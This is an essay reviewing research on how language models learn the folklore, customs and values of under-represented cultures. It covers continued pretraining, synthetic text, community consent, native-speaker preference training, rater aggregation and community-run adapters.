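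In *Do Large Language Models Know Folktales?*, Tsutsumi and Jinnai (2025) tested 31 models with 809 multiple-choice questions about *yokai*, the supernatural creatures of Japanese folklore. One question asks for the date when the *ippondatara* is most likely to appear (20 December). Models trained further on Japanese text tended to score higher than others with similar general ability in Japanese. The researchers conclude that this continued pretraining is probably the key step in learning folklore.

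The closest before-and-after comparison supports this only weakly. Llama 3.1 8B answered 49.6 per cent of the questions correctly. Other developers trained it further on Japanese text, and the first version of their model got 51.1 per cent. That is about 12 more questions out of 809, which could easily be chance. Further rounds of ordinary fine-tuning raised the score to 53.8 per cent. Preference training on general conversations helped one model and hurt two. The wider pattern across 31 models is more persuasive, but those models also differed in other ways, such as how they split Japanese into tokens.

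| Model after training | Language test | Before → after | Knowledge test | Before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NileChat, Moroccan | Reading (%) | 41 → 70 | Moroccan culture (0–10) | 2.3 → 5.9 |
| AfriqueGemma 12B | Translation (0–100) | 44 → 65 | Exams (%) | 48.8 → 49.5 |
| AfriqueQwen 14B | Translation (0–100) | 24 → 64 | Exams (%) | 39.7 → 52.2 |
| GaMS3 12B | Translation (0–1) | 0.61 → 0.70 | None on Slovene culture | |
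| Llama 3.1 Swallow 8B (v0.1) | None comparable | | Japanese folklore (%) | 49.6 → 51.1 |

NileChat, whose developers deliberately collected text about customs, has the largest gain in cultural knowledge. This fits the idea that a model needs text about a culture as well as text in its language, but the projects' tests differ too much to prove it. None of the projects used phantom items, so it is also unknown whether their models became more or less likely to confabulate.

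### How often a fact must appear

Continued pretraining can teach a model a rare fact partly because the fact makes up a larger share of the new training text. According to Vreš and colleagues, Llama 4's training used 30 trillion tokens, while GaMS3's additional training used about 140 billion. A page that appears once would make up a share of GaMS3's additional data more than 200 times as large as its share of Llama 4's. The new training also comes last, so less text follows that might overwrite the fact.

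No single number of repetitions guarantees learning. Lu and Zhang's small models usually needed more than eight, but larger ones may need fewer. A developer can raise the count by repeating texts in the training data. *AfriqueLLM*, for example, repeated 318 million tokens of Igbo to reach 1.07 billion, so each page appeared about 3.4 times on average. A custom described on two pages would appear about seven times, still fewer than Lu and Zhang's models usually needed. Repetition also doesn't vary the wording, and a model trained on only one wording of a fact may be unable to recall it when a question is phrased differently.

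El Mekki and colleagues warn, citing Gekhman and colleagues (2024), that fine-tuning a model on new facts can encourage hallucination. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that unfamiliar examples teach a model to guess blindly. A developer could train a model in an afternoon on a thousand questions about Igbo ritual, each paired with the right answer, but the model may learn to answer confidently without learning the facts.

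It is probably safer to teach the facts through continued pretraining first, then fine-tune on questions the model can now answer. NileChat's developers took a similar approach, training the model on web articles about local heritage and later fine-tuning it on questions that Command R+ had written from the same articles. A careful developer would also check which answers the model had learned, and train it to answer "I don't know" to the rest of the questions.

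### What synthetic text can and cannot add

A language model can expand one good page into many pages of synthetic training text. Given Kanu and Ogbunkwu's account, it could write a story in which a grandmother explains to a bride what a nut's five lobes mean, and a conversation between two farmers who find a five-lobed nut after planting. The meaning would then appear in several wordings and settings, which should make it easier to learn and recall.

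But if the prompt contains only the words "kola nut", the model writing the stories has to fill in the meaning from its own training. It might produce the five founding clans and repeat them in hundreds of stories, and a model trained on those stories would learn them as an established custom. The developer should therefore supply a source for every custom and have someone from the community check a sample of the stories. The method also needs a model that can already write the language, and El Mekki and colleagues doubt that one exists for extremely under-resourced languages such as Berber.

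Nyandwi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge*, used much more synthetic data to train a model that answers questions about pictures. They took about 3 million Wikidata entries on people, places, foods and other things, found photographs for them, and used templates such as "Where was this person born?" to make 22 million questions in 39 languages. They then used other models to make the wording more natural and remove pictures that didn't match.

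The trained model improved by 15 points at recognising what a picture showed, but by only 2 to 4 points on three tests of cultural understanding. This is roughly what one would expect, since Wikidata may record a shrine's name and religion but usually not what a visitor should do there. Templates can be used to turn a recorded fact into a question in every language, but they cannot supply unrecorded knowledge such as the Neeruganti elders' advice on planting.

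Training on machine-translated text can make a model's language less natural even as its automatic scores rise. Vreš and colleagues found that GaMS3's Slovene sounded slightly more machine-translated than that of their earlier models. In its first training stage, 90 per cent of the text was English Wikipedia paired with a translation by one of those earlier models. GaMS3 scored especially well at translating Wikipedia articles, which the researchers attribute partly to this training.

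Bad translations are common in the material that developers collect. Yu and colleagues gathered a billion sentence pairs from an existing translation project, and only about 4 million, or 0.4 per cent, passed their quality filter. Adding even these filtered pairs to the best mixture slightly lowered Gemma 3 12B's scores, although they had helped the 4-billion-parameter version.

Small-language Wikipedias are especially vulnerable to this kind of pollution. A few enthusiasts with translation software can add articles faster than speakers can correct them, and crawlers collect the articles as if speakers had written them. A translation system trained on these pages will repeat their mistakes and may produce more articles. In a language with little else online, such pages could make up much of a model's training data. Before training, developers should therefore have fluent readers check a sample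 from each source, including reputable ones.

### Asking people for what the web leaves out

In *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models* (2025), Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues compared what people could contribute with what databases and models already supplied. They extracted names from Wikidata for 29 countries, in categories such as dishes, clothes, festivals and landmarks. They then asked Gemini 1.5 Pro for 30 more names per category for each country, and repeated the request ten times, each time telling it what the list already contained.

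Because Gemini might make things up, three people from the country checked the 30 per cent of its suggestions that were least popular in web searches. Nobody checked the other 70 per cent. A suggestion stayed on the list if even one of the three recognised it. This rule protects customs known in only one region, but it also makes it easier for inventions to stay on the list. If each checker had a 20 per cent chance of accepting an invented dish, at least one of the three would accept it almost half the time.

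Finally, the researchers paid people in nine countries, including Ghana, India, Indonesia and Mexico, to contribute examples of foods, clothing and holidays. This produced about 200 items per category that neither Wikidata nor Gemini had supplied. Some of these items may appear elsewhere on the web, but the results show that asking people finds things the two cheaper methods miss, even in large countries.

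An item on such a list may be little more than a name. Researchers can use a name to test whether a model mentions a dish, but a model can't learn from it when people eat the dish or who must be served first. Stepanyan and colleagues used their collection to test models, not to train them. Training would require longer contributions, such as a cook's explanation of a wedding meal or a disagreement between two elders about the "dumb" kola nut.

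Recording speech suits people who rarely write their language. ABC News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI* (2026) describes Project Vaani, in which Google is paying for more than 150,000 hours of recordings from every district of India. At 150 words a minute, that would be more than a billion words. How much cultural knowledge the recordings contain will depend on what people talk about.

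Such projects are getting more money and attention. In September 2026 the Gates Foundation announced a coalition of 60 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation, that aims to reach more than 3 billion people within five years by improving AI in underrepresented languages. An Anthropic executive acknowledged the company's products lag in many African languages. The partners had not yet settled how to govern the coalition, so it was unclear how much say speakers of these languages would have.

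### Who decides what goes in

*Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2024) argues that collecting more data can repeat old injustices. Many languages have little text because colonial governments kept them out of schools, courts and administration. If wealthy companies now collect those languages without the speakers' agreement and sell the results, the speakers lose out again. The usual vocabulary, in which developers "mine" language "resources", also leaves out the speakers.

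Individual consent may not be enough. Smart and colleagues point out that some communities have their own ideas about who owns a language and its uses. For example, a singer can agree to a recording even though the song belongs to a family or a whole village. A developer who pays the singer fairly still doesn't have the owners' permission.

Permission matters more for training than for retrieval because training is hard to reverse. Developers can delete a text from a retrieval collection, but to remove it from a trained model they would have to retrain the model or try to suppress what it learned. If the model is open, as NileChat and GaMS3 are, other people may already have copies. Developers therefore need to ask before training, and a community might reasonably allow retrieval but not training, or allow training only for a model it runs itself.

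One proposal for giving communities this kind of choice is a *data commons*, a shared arrangement in which they set the conditions for using and managing their data. AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026) reports that UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, discussed the idea with Indigenous leaders and others in New York in September 2026. The conclusions, which UNESCO published in October, call for Indigenous peoples to make decisions from the earliest stages of design, not just to be included in the data.

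UNESCO, Microsoft and the research centre The GovLab also support a six-month training and mentoring programme for five or six Indigenous-led projects. According to Open Data Policy Lab's application form, *New Commons Incubator for Indigenous Languages and Cultures*, Indigenous data experts assess the proposals, and the partners will not collect, store or use data about the communities. The programme is a useful but small start. As AIthropology Lab notes, neither the programme nor the discussion binds anyone, and Microsoft helped convene a meeting about terms that technology companies would have to accept.

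One objection to negotiating with every community is that it would be slow, and many speakers want better tools now. A farmer who needs advice in Wolof gains nothing from a model that can't be trained until an agreement is reached. But communities can keep control and still get good tools. IC Magazine reports that Te Hiku Media's Māori speech recognition model, trained on archive recordings and new ones from fluent speakers, reached 92 per cent accuracy in 2021 and outperformed those of international technology companies. Māori had already benefited from decades of language revitalisation, however, and a small community without comparable institutions would need money and technical help to do the same.

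The other difficulty is that models will still have missionaries' accounts and tourists' blogs to draw on if a community withholds its data, so refusing to contribute may leave the outsiders' version as the only one. Some communities may therefore decide to publish a short account of their own while keeping their ceremonies private. Those that prefer to publish nothing should not have to correct the outsiders in order to be left alone. For the right to stay out to have much effect, developers would also have to remove restricted material that others have already put online, and train models to refer questions about it back to the community.

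## Training on the judgements of the communities concerned

A community that agrees to help can offer judgements as well as text. If its members rate answers in preference training, they can reject inventions such as the story of the five clans, which outsiders might reward. Outsiders would probably also favour advice that suits their own country.

### How training can deepen a default

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared models before and after developers turned them into chatbots. They studied four chat models built on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, two open models from 2023, using 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. The original models' answers were slightly closer to those of Nigerians than to those of Americans, but all four chat models' answers were closer to those of Americans. For Llama 2,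 the gap went from 2.5 points in Nigeria's favour in the original model to 3.5 points in America's in the chat version.

Unrepresentative raters can't be the whole explanation, because only Llama 2 Chat learned from human preferences, while the other three models learned from GPT-4's. Ordinary fine-tuning also had uneven effects. In a separate test, models had to guess the secret word from conversations in a word game. Fine-tuning raised one Mistral model's accuracy by 29 points for American speakers, 20 for Nigerians and 15 for Indians, although the base model was about equally inaccurate for all three.

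A biased reward model doesn't always pass on its bias. The reward model used to train the chatbot Starling ranked countries much as Americans did in a Gallup poll (a correlation of 0.93 with the 2017 results), but Starling's own ranking stayed close to that of its base model. Ryan and colleagues suggest this happened because the training included few questions that called for opinions about countries. Developers therefore need to check which questions the raters see as well as who the raters are.

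Many training examples have little to do with culture. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) used a model to label 5.6 million examples from public datasets. The model labelled 65 per cent of a pretraining sample as having cultural content, compared with 12 per cent of a fine-tuning set, 18 per cent of a preference set and less than 1 per cent of a set for teaching reasoning. These figures are rough because human labellers often disagreed about what counts as cultural, and the pretraining sample gave small languages extra weight.

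*The Alignment Veto* (2025) proposes that preference training can also block culturally sensitive answers without erasing the information behind them. In the models it examined, early layers carried a weak signal of differences between countries, and this signal seemed to reverse in the late layers. The analysis included no models from before preference training, so it can't show that the training caused the reversal.

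### What native speakers' preferences changed

In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) tested whether native speakers' choices could improve a model's answers about their cultures. They collected 3,490 questions, mostly about Chinese, Arab and Japanese cultures, and 31,700 answers. Many questions came from existing datasets, which had few about manners or everyday habits. Native speakers who had lived abroad wrote 646 more, drawing on online posts about culture shock. One question is whether the time on a Chinese cinema ticket is when the film or the trailers start.

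People rarely write down their own community's social norms. Chinese annotators knew the answers to 96 per cent of a set of questions about Chinese social norms without looking them up. When Guo and colleagues searched Google for the same questions, the best of the top ten results scored an average of 2.7 out of 10.

Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese annotators rated answers from nine models on a scale of 1 to 10. For each question, the researchers paired the highest-rated answer with the lowest-rated one. They then trained on these pairs using *direct preference optimisation*, which makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one without a separate reward model. GPT-4o scored answers to 150 new questions per culture, and its scores correlated strongly with native speakers' ratings (0.93). The table shows average scores out of 10 before and after training.

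| Model | Chinese | Arab | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

Training on these preferences worked better than training on three general preference datasets in 26 of 28 comparisons. Guo and colleagues describe the general data as 3 to 17 times larger. That fits the largest Arabic and Japanese sets, but the Chinese sets were about the same size as *CARE* or smaller. Even training on a quarter of the Chinese pairs, fewer than 400 questions, brought some improvement.

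Fine-tuning on *CARE*'s correct answers was much less reliable, lowering the score in 7 of 12 cases. Qwen's Chinese score, for example, fell from 7.29 to 5.40. This could be another case of the blind guessing that Kang and colleagues described, though the experiment did not test for it.

Guo and colleagues conclude that a model must have learned something about a culture before preference training can help. Consistent with this, Mistral, the weakest model, gained the least in all three cultures. But Llama gained the most in all three, even though its Chinese score started only slightly above Mistral's. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned little. Llama may have learned a good deal about China but expressed it poorly, in which case preference training helped it use that knowledge.

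### Bringing out knowledge and supplying it

Preference data can bring out what a model knows but adds little to it. If none of the candidate answers about the five-lobed kola nut mentions procreation, an Igbo rater can only choose the least bad one. The model may learn to stop saying that the lobes stand for five clans, but it won't learn that they signify procreation.

Guo and colleagues' Japanese results allow a more direct test of the rule, because the team applied the same preferences to the original models and to versions that other developers had already trained further on Japanese text.

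| Model | Original | Preferences only | Japanese text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.63 | 3.11 | 5.69 | 6.01 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.09 | 5.28 | 6.51 | 6.61 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.34 | 2.35 | 3.41 | 3.81 |

Training on the Japanese text added 1.1 to 3.1 points, and training on the preferences then added another 0.1 to 0.4. Mistral fits the rule best, since preferences barely raised its score until it had been trained on more Japanese text. Llama and Gemma, however, gained slightly less from preferences after the extra text than before it. The developers had also fine-tuned the Japanese versions, and better Japanese probably raised their scores too, so not all of the gain from the first step came from new cultural knowledge.

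Sahu and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments support the same conclusion. The researchers added labels to a general training set, marking for example which examples were about culture and which country they concerned. A small model trained on the labelled data was 8 points more accurate on social norms than one trained on the same data without labels, but 1 point less accurate on everyday cultural facts. The labels added no facts about any culture, but they may have helped the model apply what it had learned. Training a finished model further on the cultural part of the data changed its score on norms by only 0.2 points and lowered its mathematics score by 5 points.

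### Regional models with foreign habits

A model built for a region doesn't necessarily reflect the people there. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared six models made for Indian languages with six global ones, all from 2025 or earlier. On a map of national values based on the World Values Survey, the average American was closer to the average Indian than any Indian model was. A model's country of origin was a poor guide to its values here, as it was for the Chinese-made models that answered moral surveys more like Americans.

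Regional training also added little cultural knowledge. Agarwal and colleagues compared four Indian models with the global models they were based on. On 46 questions about Indian customs, three of the four did worse than the original and one did slightly better. On 29 questions about Indian etiquette, Sarvam-M got 35 per cent right, against 61 per cent for Mistral 3.1, the model it was based on. In one example, Sarvam-M approved of a guest passing the salt with her left hand, which many Indians consider disrespectful.

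The researchers then had 115 Indians write short texts, most of them with suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M. When the subject was a favourite food or public figure, 92 per cent of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian. One participant writing about Indian Independence Day received a suggestion to celebrate with a barbecue. When the instructions identified the user as Indian, all the first suggestions were Indian, but the descriptions still used phrases such as "spices that tell a story".

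Agarwal and colleagues blame the training data. Several developers had translated English instructions into Indian languages, so the examples reflected neither Indian customs nor preferences. The results therefore provide little evidence of what a model could learn from Indian raters. It is also debatable whether a model should match every national opinion. On one survey question, 30 per cent of Indians said that military rule would be a very good way to govern, while Sarvam-M put almost all its probability on "very bad".

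### Asking people in several countries

Raters can choose an answer that reflects local values only if they are offered one. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw everyday requests with four possible answers, some expressing opposing values. For "I'm struggling with a loss", for example, one answer might draw on faith and another offer secular comfort. People's choices varied widely within every country. The answers 21 models gave in English varied much less and reflected only 41 per cent of people's preferences.

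Developers usually produce candidate answers by running a model several times. In this study, only about 15 per cent of the sets of four answers produced this way included one that expressed traditional values. When the researchers instead asked one model for four answers "that represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60 per cent.

Using more varied candidate answers made a large difference to training. With ordinary candidates, models hardly learned to favour a given set of values, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. With the more varied ones, most fine-tuned models beat their original versions in roughly 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons. An AI judge chose the preferred answers and scored the results, so the comparisons show what models can learn from the data, not whether people liked the new answers. The approach also depends on the model being able to produce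 the missing view when prompted, which may not hold for a tradition that barely appears in its training data.

Zhang and colleagues used varied candidates to build Community Alignment, a set of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are not in English. An earlier dataset, *PRISM* (2024), had participants from 75 countries, but more than 40 per cent of the participants were from the United States and Britain.

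*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) covered 20 countries without asking anyone to compare answers. It used survey responses from 100 people per country, chosen to match the national mix of sex, age and education. Language models then turned each person's responses into everyday dilemmas, each with one answer the person would presumably prefer and one they would not. This produced about 500,000 pairs of answers.

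The researchers trained separate versions of Llama 3.1 8B for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They compared each version's answers with the country's scores in a different survey, one of middle managers. Training reduced the average error by between 16 per cent (Japan) and 28 per cent (India), whereas naming the country in the prompt reduced it by at most 6 per cent. In blind comparisons, people in India and Japan judged the trained model's answers more typical of their country about 70 per cent of the time. The result for Brazil, 58 per cent, could be due to chance. The researchers did not run the test in Malaysia and Zimbabwe because the recruitment platform had too few participants there.

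Survey answers may be a poor guide to what people would want in a real dilemma. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) presents Re³Culture, a dataset built with more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants chose situations they considered realistic, important and distinctive in their culture. They then ranked the values at stake and explained how someone should act. Their general answers to value surveys only weakly predicted these rankings, and the rankings could reverse from one topic to another.

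Yao and colleagues also argue that a rater's choice between two answers is an ambiguous signal. A rater may prefer an answer because it is clearer, and two people may favour the same advice for different reasons, as in the dilemma about Onyx.

The method would need changes for a poorly documented community. GPT-5.2 searched the web and removed situations that seemed unrealistic before participants saw them. This filter could easily remove a dilemma that is common in a village but that nobody has discussed online. Community members should therefore be able to propose situations themselves.

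### Whose judgements, and how many

The number of raters needed depends on what they are judging. Two knowledgeable elders from the same area may be enough to confirm what five lobes mean there, but not to represent how people across a region think about divorce. If a community is split 60 to 40, a majority vote among five random members will favour the minority view about 32 per cent of the time. The figure falls to 15 per cent with 25 members and about 2 per cent with 101.

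Guo and colleagues reported high agreement among their raters, but they had deliberately left out controversial topics, and two people did the main ratings for the entire Arab world. Re³Culture has at least 150 people per community. A random sample of 150 has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, which rises to about 25 for a subgroup of 15. A larger sample also wouldn't settle who has the authority to speak for a community, because the selection method may leave people out, such as elders from an online panel or young women from a council of elders.

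When raters disagree, developers often keep only the average score or the majority's choice. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) warns that this rewards a model equally for taking a firm position whether people agree or not. A typical reward model estimates the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B as

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*d*))

where *d* is A's score minus B's. If six of ten raters choose A and the developer keeps all ten votes, the best value of *d* is ln(6 ÷ 4), or about 0.4. If nine choose A, it is ln(9 ÷ 1), or about 2.2. If the developer keeps only the majority's choice, both cases look unanimous, and training pushes *d* as high as it can.

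Keeping the individual votes is therefore better, but a model trained to earn the highest score may still give answer A nearly every time. The candidate answers should also include one that describes the disagreement. For the "dumb" kola nut, that answer could give both accounts, and raters could then judge whether it represents both customs fairly.

Training on a national average can also teach a stereotype. The five country versions in *PLURAL* preserved only about 18 per cent of the real variation between the countries. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) similarly found that fine-tuning on cultural data brought answers closer to those of the target groups but made every model it tested less sensitive to differences between the people the model was asked to represent.

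The wording of the question put to raters can hide stereotyping. In *PLURAL*, evaluators chose the answer "more typical of values commonly held" in their country, and one praised an answer as "quintessentially Indian". A stereotyped answer could be rated highly on that question. Developers should also ask raters whether the answer would be useful to them and whether it assumes anything false about them.

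### One model or many

The case for a single adaptable model is partly practical, since few small communities can afford to build and maintain their own. *Fluent but Foreign* shows that a regional version can easily fall behind the model it came from. Guo and colleagues found that a mixture of native and foreign examples taught Llama more about Chinese and Arab culture than the same number of native examples alone. A shared model can also serve people who don't fit one national category, such as an Igbo woman in London who wants advice about a Yoruba wedding.

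The company that runs a shared model decides its default behaviour, and people may have to name their culture each time to get a suitable answer. A community with its own model can choose the default, keep its data private and exclude certain subjects. It could also encourage advice that would be rare in a global product, such as consulting relatives before taking a job abroad. Under local control, however, a government or dominant faction could present its preferences as those of the whole community.

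A compromise is to add an *adapter*, a relatively small set of extra parameters, to a strong open model. A community could train the adapter on its own judgements, run the combined model on its own computers and withdraw the adapter if members object. The community would have to retrain and retest the adapter for each new base model, but this costs much less than building a language model from scratch.

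For most poorly documented communities, an adapter seems the better choice if the base model has already learned something about them. If it hasn't, the community needs text first. A separate model makes more sense for a community with a large archive, steady funding and a strong reason not to depend on an outside developer. Either way, the new version has to answer the community's own questions better than the original does. Most of the Indian models in *Fluent but Foreign* would have failed that test.
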